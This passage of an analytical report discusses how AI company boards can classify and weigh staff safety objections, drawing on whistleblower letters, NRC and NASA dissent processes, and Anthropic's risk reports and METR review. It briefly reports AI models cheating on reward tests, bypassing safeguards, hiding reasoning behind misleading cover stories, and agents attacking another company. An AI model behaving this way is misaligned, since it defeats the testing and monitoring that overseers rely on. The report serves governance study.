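| A tester says the team skipped the virus test before the last release | Yes, in the test log | Yes, if the safety framework requires the test | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer says the whole industry is moving too fast | No | No | Partly, since there is less time to test | Only of their own team |
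| A recruiter says the company should not work for the armed forces | Yes, if there is a contract | Only if a published policy rules it out | Not stated | No |
| A designer says advertising will ruin the product | No | No | Not stated | Perhaps |
| A researcher says a rival is wrong to give its models away | Yes, but about the rival | No | Yes, but outside the company | No |

An objection's topic is a poor guide to its value. Suppose the designer adds that the advertising team has retrained the model to keep people talking, and that the model now does worse on tests of how it treats suicidal users. The objection is still about advertising, but it now includes a checkable fact and an explanation of how users could be harmed, so sorting objections by topic would misclassify it.

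### Where the tests fail

Sales targets were a root cause of the cheating at Wells Fargo, but a banker's complaint in 2005 that they were too high would have failed most of these tests. The targets broke no rule, the banker might not have known of any false accounts, and the complaint would have been about business strategy.

An engineer who says that an AI company is racing its rivals may be raising a safety objection, because a strategy of racing can explain why a manager cut a test from ten days to five. Other strategic objections are also about safety but are harder to check. For example, some staff worry that courts and voters could lose the power to restrain whoever controls the most capable AI, and no test log could confirm that.

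Requiring direct knowledge is unfair to people the company keeps information from. If only six employees may see the results of a dangerous experiment, everyone else's worry about it is hearsay. Asking for a mechanism can also be too demanding, because the first person to see a model behave strangely may not know how the behaviour could hurt anyone. Asking whether the company broke a commitment will rarely identify a safety objection at a company that has made few commitments.

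The tests are therefore better for deciding who should look at an objection, and how soon, than for deciding whether it counts. If a tester reports first-hand knowledge of a skipped test, someone should investigate within a week, even if the danger falls short of California's statutory threshold. An argument that the company is racing may belong on the agenda of the board's next strategy meeting.

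### The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

The 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 were current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies had a lot of private information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it, while broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from speaking out. They asked companies for four promises:

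- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

They also accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

OpenAI, which had already begun to release former employees from its non-disparagement clauses, defended its safety record that August.

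The letter did not mention a specific model, test or release, so OpenAI's directors could not infer from it that any particular model was dangerous. But the signatories knew the contracts they had signed when they joined or left, and a director could have checked their claim about confidentiality by reading the company's standard ones.

All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while the one who still worked at Google DeepMind gave his. Four people are too few to prove much, but their anonymity fits the fear of retaliation described in the letter. It also gave OpenAI's board a reason to doubt that a low number of internal reports meant staff had few concerns.

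### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

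Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work on it. Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

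The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now, despite Gold's headline. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording let people sign even if they doubted that the time to intervene had come. A company that classified the letter based on Gold's headline would have recorded hundreds of objections to its current pace that its staff had not made.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous each company is. Signing was presumably easier at a company whose chief executive had signed, and the list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as safety researchers. Simon Willison, who writes a software blog, gave a later total of 1,324, but publicity alone could explain the increase.

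The 70 public comments show how much the signatories disagreed, although each counts as one signature in the total. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who works on preparing for misaligned models, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.

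A few comments contain leads that a board could follow. Hadfield also wrote that he had seen how the pace "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", so a director could ask him for examples. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. The company's test schedules would show whether its teams had enough time. Spending an hour reading the comments would be more useful to a director than knowing the number of signatures.

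Although senior executives had signed openly, 267 signatories (24%) kept their names off the public list. Some may have feared their managers, and others harassment by strangers. A staff survey could help a board find out which fear is more common at its own company.

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson both signed before they resigned that autumn. The executives who stayed had also signed, so a signature would have been a poor predictor of who would leave.

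### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

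Mills's sources described two technical problems. First, developers train models by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, but more capable models become better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or produce a misleading "cover story". Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

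An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the accusation about profits.

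This report passes more of the tests than either open letter. Hidden reasoning is a mechanism of harm, because people who can't see what a model is planning may not stop it in time. It is also a checkable fact, since a director could ask in how many test runs the monitors found misleading reasoning and how the company estimates the number they missed. The director could check Anthropic's reply just as easily by asking how long the delay lasted and what changed during it.

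The board could not infer how many of its own employees agreed. Two dozen people would be only about 3% of the 863 Anthropic and OpenAI employees on the July list, and Mills did not say how many of her sources worked at each company. Several sources may have described the same tests. The fear about profits is also harder to check, though a board could look at who prevailed in every recent dispute between safety staff and executives over a release date.

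Someone classifying these concerns would also need to record which decision each person opposed. Keeping a model inside the company would satisfy an employee who opposed its release but not one who opposed training it. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, researchers warned that even internal testing and use carry risks.

### A letter about military use

Objections to military work can be moral, political or about safety, and one letter may contain all three. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a dispute that began when Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. Staff at both companies signed a letter accusing officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits and trying to divide them "with fear that the other will give in".

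An official could answer that an elected government, rather than its suppliers, should decide how its armed forces use lawful technology. An executive could add that if a careful company refuses the work, a less careful one will take it.

Most signatories had presumably not seen a draft contract, so their signatures would be weak evidence about its terms. But the letter would give a board reason to check whether the contract would remove a restriction the company has publicly promised to keep, and whether anyone has tested the model for the military's intended tasks. A model that misidentifies one target in 50 is a safety problem whatever one thinks of the armed forces.

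Some staff object to military work on moral grounds, and would still object if every promise in the contract were kept and the model worked perfectly. Their objection is not evidence that the model is unsafe. The board still owes them an answer, and hundreds of signatures may be a sign that people could leave.

### Differing professional opinions at the US nuclear regulator

The NRC has a formal dissent process for its own staff that does not depend on guessing why someone disagrees. Under the directive that NRC (2023) issued, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy matter. It works as follows:

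1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first.
2. If that fails, the employee files a form describing the agency's position, the objection and what could happen if the agency ignores it. The employee also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low.
3. A programme manager screens the form, with a goal of ten business days, and may try to settle the matter informally.
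4. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. It should include someone from the employee's list of suggested members, and nobody on it should have authority over the employee. People who helped form the disputed position stay off it where possible.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee before reviewing them.
6. A senior manager reads the panel's report, decides and gives reasons. Employees can appeal, but contractors cannot.

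Under the directive, review panels should not consider the employee's "qualifications or possible motives." The NRC still sorts by subject, sending misconduct and personnel grievances elsewhere, and it normally won't reopen an issue without significant new information. It does not accept anonymous opinions, but an employee can ask a manager to file one for them without revealing who wrote it.

Staff who helped write or review a document can use a separate non-concurrence process while it is still in draft. An employee who is unhappy with the response can then file a differing professional opinion, according to UCS's *Chillin’ at the NRC*.

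Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year, but staff use the two processes only about ten times a year or less. Fears that inviting disagreement would overwhelm the agency therefore look exaggerated, though the forms and delays may have deterred people.

NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed opinions and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey did not cover people who had filed an opinion and then left the agency, including any who left because of how it had treated them.

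*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a later internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes. People who had filed objections worried mainly about whether the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases worried mainly about the effort involved. Harrison concluded that the number of filings does not measure how well the processes work.

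The clearest weakness of the process has been its slowness. In 2023 the goal was to decide within 135 business days, or 27 weeks. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only one generator, and NRC staff filed opinions opposing the agency's approval. A panel that took 27 weeks would have answered about four months after the 62 days ended.

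In March 2026 the NRC cut its goal to between 11 and 21 business days, and to between 11 and 15 for non-concurrences. It now uses a screening tool to focus effort on the issues that matter most for safety. Two trials of the faster non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. A tester who objects two weeks before a release leaves ten business days for a review, so an AI company would need to match the speed of those trials or postpone the release. It would also need a strict rule on exceptions. In 2018 an NRC manager with a "compelling reason" could sign a disputed document before the review had finished, and an AI company could easily treat a launch date as such a reason.

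### NASA's process after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after foam damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. NASA's later rules let people who disagree with a decision have their dissent recorded and taken to higher levels of management.

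In a comparison with other organisations, Harrison notes that NASA separates authority over a programme from technical authority. This means the people responsible for the schedule and budget don't have the final say on whether the engineering is sound. NASA also had an ombudsman and, unlike the NRC in its 2023 directive, an option to dissent anonymously.

NASA measured its dissent process only through questions in its safety culture surveys. Without a record of how many people dissented and what happened to them, it is hard to judge whether the process would have helped the Columbia engineers. An AI company could copy the separation of authority by giving someone outside the release team the final say on disputed test results. It should also keep the records that NASA's process lacked.

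### Two ways to get it wrong

Suppose staff raise 100 objections in a year, and 20 contain real evidence about the company's present risk. A strict filter may dismiss some of those 20 as ideology, while a loose one may also count general disagreement from the other 80 in the board's risk indicator.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real evidence it lets through | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
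| Other objections it lets through | 4 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Total it lets through | 16 | 59 |
| Real evidence it misses | 8 | 1 |
| Total if the other objections double to 160 | 20 (up 25%) | 99 (up 68%) |

The loose filter is much better for finding problems. Reading the 43 extra objections would take 86 hours, at two hours each, which is little time to spend on finding seven more real warnings. But the loose filter's total is a poor indicator of trends. If an industry-wide argument doubled the number of general objections, the total would rise by 68% even with no change in the company's models.

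A company can use both filters by having someone read everything that passes the loose one and showing the board the trend in what passes the strict one. The board should also see the number of other objections separately, because a sudden rise may indicate a strategic problem like Wells Fargo's sales targets.

### Who should do the coding

At least two people outside the line of management should code each objection independently, without seeing who wrote it. They should apply the four tests separately instead of choosing a single label, and keep the objection's original wording. If they disagree on whether an objection is evidence of present risk, the company should treat it as evidence until someone has checked.

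The board should also see how often the coders agree. Suppose they code 50 objections. Both see evidence of present risk in ten and neither sees any in 30. They disagree on the other ten, with each coder alone in seeing a risk in five. Their agreement rate is 80%, which sounds high, but two people who each marked 30% of objections at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

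κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders have therefore achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance, so they need clearer definitions or more practice. If they agreed on ten of only 12 objections, their long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. Practising on old cases would give a better estimate. High agreement would still not prove them right, because two people who depend on the same employer may share its blind spots, so at least one should come from outside the company.

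The most serious objection to any such filter is that management can abuse it. OpenAI's 2024 policy, for example, treated objections to product launches as business disagreements. An executive who wanted fewer safety concerns on record would only have to widen a category like that.

The board can make this harder by choosing the coders itself and letting employees see and contest how the coders classified their objections. A director should also read a random sample of the objections the coders set aside. If the coders set aside 40 objections, four of them wrongly, a sample of ten would include at least one of the four about 70% of the time.

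Staff can also abuse the system. Someone who opposes the company's whole strategy could report dozens of trivial breaches to delay a release. Harrison found that senior NRC managers did not want to restrict who could file an objection, and preferred to match the effort of each review to the issue's importance. An AI company that did the same could close trivial cases quickly, but would still have to investigate if one turned out to involve a skipped test.

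## Reading the indicators together at board level

After a silent quarter, the board of the hypothetical AI company put the probability that its testing team was fearful at 40%, and the probability that it was untroubled also at 40%. Asking the team to rate how safe it is to speak up can help distinguish the two. Suppose 70% of fearful teams would give a low score, compared with 10% of other teams. A low score would then raise the probability that this team is fearful from 40% to 82%, and a high score would lower it to 18%.

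Fear can distort the survey too. If only 30% of fearful teams dared to give a low score, a low score would still raise the probability that a team is fearful to 67%, but a high score would lower it only to 34%. A board should therefore give more weight to a low score than to a high one.

### Correcting the report count

A survey can also correct the count for a whole company, such as the one with 1,000 staff whose reports fell from 30 to 12. Rearranging the reporting formula gives an estimate of the concerns:

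estimated concerns = reports ÷ share of concerns reported

If the survey finds that half of those with a concern reported it in the first year and one in ten in the second, the company had about 60 concerns in the first year and 120 in the second. The second figure depends heavily on the survey:

| Share reported in year two | Estimated concerns in year two | Compared with 60 in year one |
|---|---|---|
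| 5% | 240 | Four times as many |
| 10% | 120 | Twice as many |
| 20% | 60 | No change |
| 50% | 24 | 60% fewer |

Even a rough estimate of the share is useful to the board, because concerns rose if the share was below 20% and fell if it was above. In the earlier survey example, six of 60 people with a concern had used a formal channel, which gave a plausible range of 4% to 21% for the share and therefore 57 to 300 for the number of concerns. The board could rule out a large fall in concerns, but could not tell whether they had stayed level or risen fivefold.

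The estimate also depends on three assumptions:

- Staff and the compliance team mean the same thing by a concern, in both years. If the second survey also counted everyday doubts that nobody would think of reporting, the share reported would look too low and the estimate would be too high.
- People answer honestly. Suppose there really were 120 concerns in the second year and staff kept quiet about 108. If half of the silent people also told the survey that they had no concern, the share reported would appear to be 18% and the estimate would be only 66. The board would miss most of the increase because of the fear it was trying to measure.
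- Each concern produces at most one report. If three of the 12 reports were reminders from people who had already written, the estimate would drop from 120 to 90.

The survey also provides a second estimate to check the first. If 60 of 600 respondents had a concern, about 100 of all 1,000 staff probably did, which is fairly close to the first estimate of 120. This direct estimate is too low if worried people skip the survey. The division avoids that problem as long as the worried people who do respond are typical in how often they report. Both estimates leave out anyone who resigned before the survey, so the board also needs the answers from exit interviews.

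### What different combinations suggest

The table gives the most likely interpretation of seven combinations of indicators, assuming the changes are too large to be due to chance. These interpretations are judgements, and nobody appears to have tested them against later events at AI companies.

| Reports | Willingness to speak | Anonymous share | Departures | Outside complaints | Likeliest reading | Rival reading | Next question |
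|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Steady or up | Steady | Steady | Steady | Staff have fewer concerns | Managers are settling more of them in conversation | Do test logs also show fewer problems? |
| Down | Down | Up | Up | Up | Staff are afraid to report | One bitter dispute explains most of the changes | What happened to the people who gave their names last year? |
| Down | Steady | Steady | Up, then down | Steady | The people who used to object have left | Shares vested, and one event had inflated last year's reports | How many of last year's reporters still work here? |
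| Up | Up | Down | Steady | Steady | Staff trust the channel more | The models have become more dangerous | Are the new reports more serious? |
| Up | Steady | Steady | Up | Up | Staff see more danger, or see nothing done about it | Many people object to a single decision | How many separate events do the reports cover? |
| Steady | Down | Steady | Steady | Steady | Trust is falling, but staff have more to report | Different people answered the survey | Did the same teams respond both times? |
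| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Up | Staff doubt that internal reports change anything | A new law made outside reporting easier | Did the complainants try the company first? |

One unpopular reorganisation could cause all the changes in the second row, so five measures that move together are weaker evidence than five independent warnings. Directors could write down their own interpretation of the indicators before they see management's explanation, which may sound convincing simply because it comes first.

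### Alert levels at both ends

Many risk indicators have only an upper alert level. A company that set only an upper level for safety reports would have received no alert when reports fell from 30 to 12, and its managers would have a reason to keep the number down.

At 30 reports a year, the company expects 7.5 a quarter. By chance alone, two or fewer would arrive in about 2% of quarters, and 14 or more in another 2%. If the board set alerts at those levels, it would get a false alarm about once every six years. If the expected number then fell to 12 a year, the board would have an 89% chance of getting at least one low alert within a year. Either alert should prompt the board to ask questions without presuming that anyone has done something wrong. The alert levels also need to change with headcount.

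An alert for unusually few reports doesn't work when the expected number is small. If a team normally files two reports a quarter, a quarter with none means little. A low count over a full year is more informative, because the team would file eight on average and would file two or fewer by chance only about 1.4% of the time. As a rough rule, the period should be long enough for the team to file at least three reports on average, since the chance of none is then 5% or less.

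The board should also see trends by unit. Suppose the company's total stays at 30 reports a year, but reports from the biological testing team fall from six to one while the rest of the company files five more. If that team normally files six a year, it would file one or none by chance in less than 2% of years. But a board that watched 20 such teams would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one fall like this by chance, so it should decide in advance which teams matter most.

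### What directors should read and whom they should meet

Numbers cannot tell directors which case needs a decision this week. They also need a page or two on the most serious open cases, short enough that nobody has to search through 150 pages as Wells Fargo's directors did. An entry about the tester's virus result could read:

> Nine days before a model's release, a tester reports that it gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. The tester's manager has read the results and considers the safeguards sufficient, but nobody outside the release team has checked them. An outside virologist will give an opinion on Thursday.

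This gives a director enough information to ask whether the release can wait. The person who handles the case should write the entry and, where possible, let the tester correct it and remove identifying details.

The people who run the channel should send the figures and case summaries directly to a board committee of non-executive directors. Executives can receive the same papers on the same day and attach comments, but they should not be able to edit the papers. At Wells Fargo, the dismissal total was cut from a draft before the directors saw it. The committee can protect the channel's independence by deciding who runs it, what they are paid and whether they are dismissed.

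Executives can fairly object to this arrangement because they often know why a number changed, and a compliance officer may not. They can explain the change in comments without controlling what the directors see.

Directors should also meet safety staff without executives present, perhaps twice a year, because an employee may tell a director something they would never put on a form. They should see everyone on a team in turn so that nobody stands out. They can ask which decision of the past six months worried people most and whether the board's papers described it fairly. Some people will use the meeting to lobby for a larger budget or against a rival team, so a director should hear the manager's account before acting on what staff say.

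### Why a single score or a bonus would do harm

A single "speak-up score" can hide a sharp fall in one of the indicators it combines, although it would be easy for busy directors to follow from year to year. Suppose a company averages four marks out of 100, for retention, speed of closing cases, awareness of the channel and willingness to speak. In the first year all four are 70. In the second they are 95, 90, 65 and 30. The average is still 70, although willingness to speak has fallen by more than half. Retention may have improved because the people who objected had already left.

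Changing the weights in a combined score would not solve this. The score must still treat a fall in reports as either good or bad, when the right reading can depend on whether staff are willing to speak up. Reading the separate figures side by side takes a director only a few minutes longer.

Tying executives' pay to these measures would leave the board without a warning system when it most needed one, because every measure is easy to improve without making anything safer. An executive paid for few reports can discourage them, and one paid for many can ask staff to file trivial ones. Executives can meet a target for closing cases quickly by investigating less thoroughly, and a retention target by moving an unhappy researcher to another team instead of dealing with the objection. There is still a respectable argument for tying pay to the measures, because an executive who earns a bonus for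 shipping models and nothing for listening to testers is likely to overrule them.

A company could instead cut the pay of an executive who retaliates against someone or hides a report from the board. This penalizes conduct without tying pay to the indicators. The executive would have a strong reason to contest a finding of misconduct, so someone independent should make it.

### What AI companies are known to tell their boards

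No AI company appears to have said publicly that it gives its board a combined set of indicators like this. Some boards may receive one in private.

In its published Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to giving its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of the policy, confirmed or not. It must also tell the board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk. The commitment does not cover survey results or departures, and it does not specify who prepares the updates. If a tester files a report two weeks before a release and it is still unconfirmed on release day, the board might not learn of it until the next quarterly update.

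The board also receives staff criticism through Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff comment on the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve the report. They then send it with the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so the directors normally read the criticism after the decision. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

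### Who can read the unredacted risk reports

Anthropic also uses its staff to check what it leaves out of the public versions of its reports. In February 2026, it promised to share the final, unredacted reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. Employees could then raise a concern if they thought the public version omitted something important for judging the risk. This check matters because heavy redactions in a report on a sufficiently capable model make an outside review compulsory.

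In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the rule so that at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, while the other regular-clearance staff receive one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. This concern is reasonable when a leak could help a criminal or a competitor.

Two hundred readers may be enough to catch a misleading omission. If each independently had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, at least one would do so about 87% of the time. But colleagues often take their cue from one another, and the policy does not say how Anthropic chooses the 200. The August 2026 report was also 186 pages long, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A director could ask how many of the 200 had read it, how many worked on safety and whether anyone had objected to a redaction.

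Risk reports can also help a board test the reporting channel. In his account of the August report, thezvi writes that work by outside contractors ran for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The gap affected about 133 million exchanges. For each such failure, directors could ask whether any employee noticed it earlier and, if so, whom they told.

Anthropic (2026) changed its policy in April to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not used this power for the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should next time.

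### METR's question about whistleblowing

METR, an outside reviewer, has already asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about one of its risk reports or the documents it relied on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers that report, which examined whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

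The answer, at least as METR published it, is narrower than the question. It might not count an employee who thought the risk report was misleading but didn't think it broke any rule. It also gives a count of zero without showing how many staff knew about the channel or would have dared to use it. Still, the question was worth asking, because it put the company on record with an outsider. A fuller question would cover the number of safety reports of every kind and the latest survey estimate of the share of concerns that staff report.

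METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny. One was that METR had received all the information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The answers remain unpublished.

To test Anthropic's written claims, METR sought interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test, because if one employee in ten knew of an error, METR would need to interview 22 randomly chosen employees for a 90% chance of reaching at least one who knew.

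One of the checklist answers needed correcting. Anthropic had indicated that training put negligible pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Directors can ask follow-up questions of this kind too.

### Assessors inside the company

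A reviewer who works inside the company could ask many more people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees. The evaluators would be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

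There have been two small trials of embedded evaluation. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access.

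Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators' findings move up in stages:

1. A named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, receives the findings and answers for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
3. Particularly serious concerns go to a government body if the company has still not dealt with them. The proposal treats this as a later step, because companies may refuse to host evaluators voluntarily if it applies from the start.

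The proposal does not specify how serious a concern must be to move up a stage. It says evaluators should be able to take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the company or their own employer. Their contracts would need to include this protection, since California's SB 53 does not cover outside evaluators.

Embedded evaluators would hear about staff concerns almost by accident, because the proposal's minimum scope is technical. It covers how internal agents are monitored, what limits are placed on them, and whether models behave as intended. But evaluators could interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some employees may reveal concerns they have not raised with management. Others may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of the evaluators' sight. The proposal also suggests asking technical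 staff whether today's methods for keeping models safe will still work in three, six and twelve months. A board could compare their answers with what executives tell it.

Evaluators could also interview staff, asking whether they had had a safety concern and whether they had reported it. Forty interviews would not replace a survey, because the estimate would be too imprecise. If 12 people had had a concern and three of them had reported it, the true share of concerned staff who reported could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. But evaluators could find out why the other nine kept quiet, without relying on the employer's questionnaire.

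The first stage has a weakness at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves the risk reports and receives staff reports of possible breaches. If evaluators found that a risk report had ignored a tester's objection, they would first have to tell one of the two people who approved it. Evaluators need a way to take findings like that directly to the board committee.
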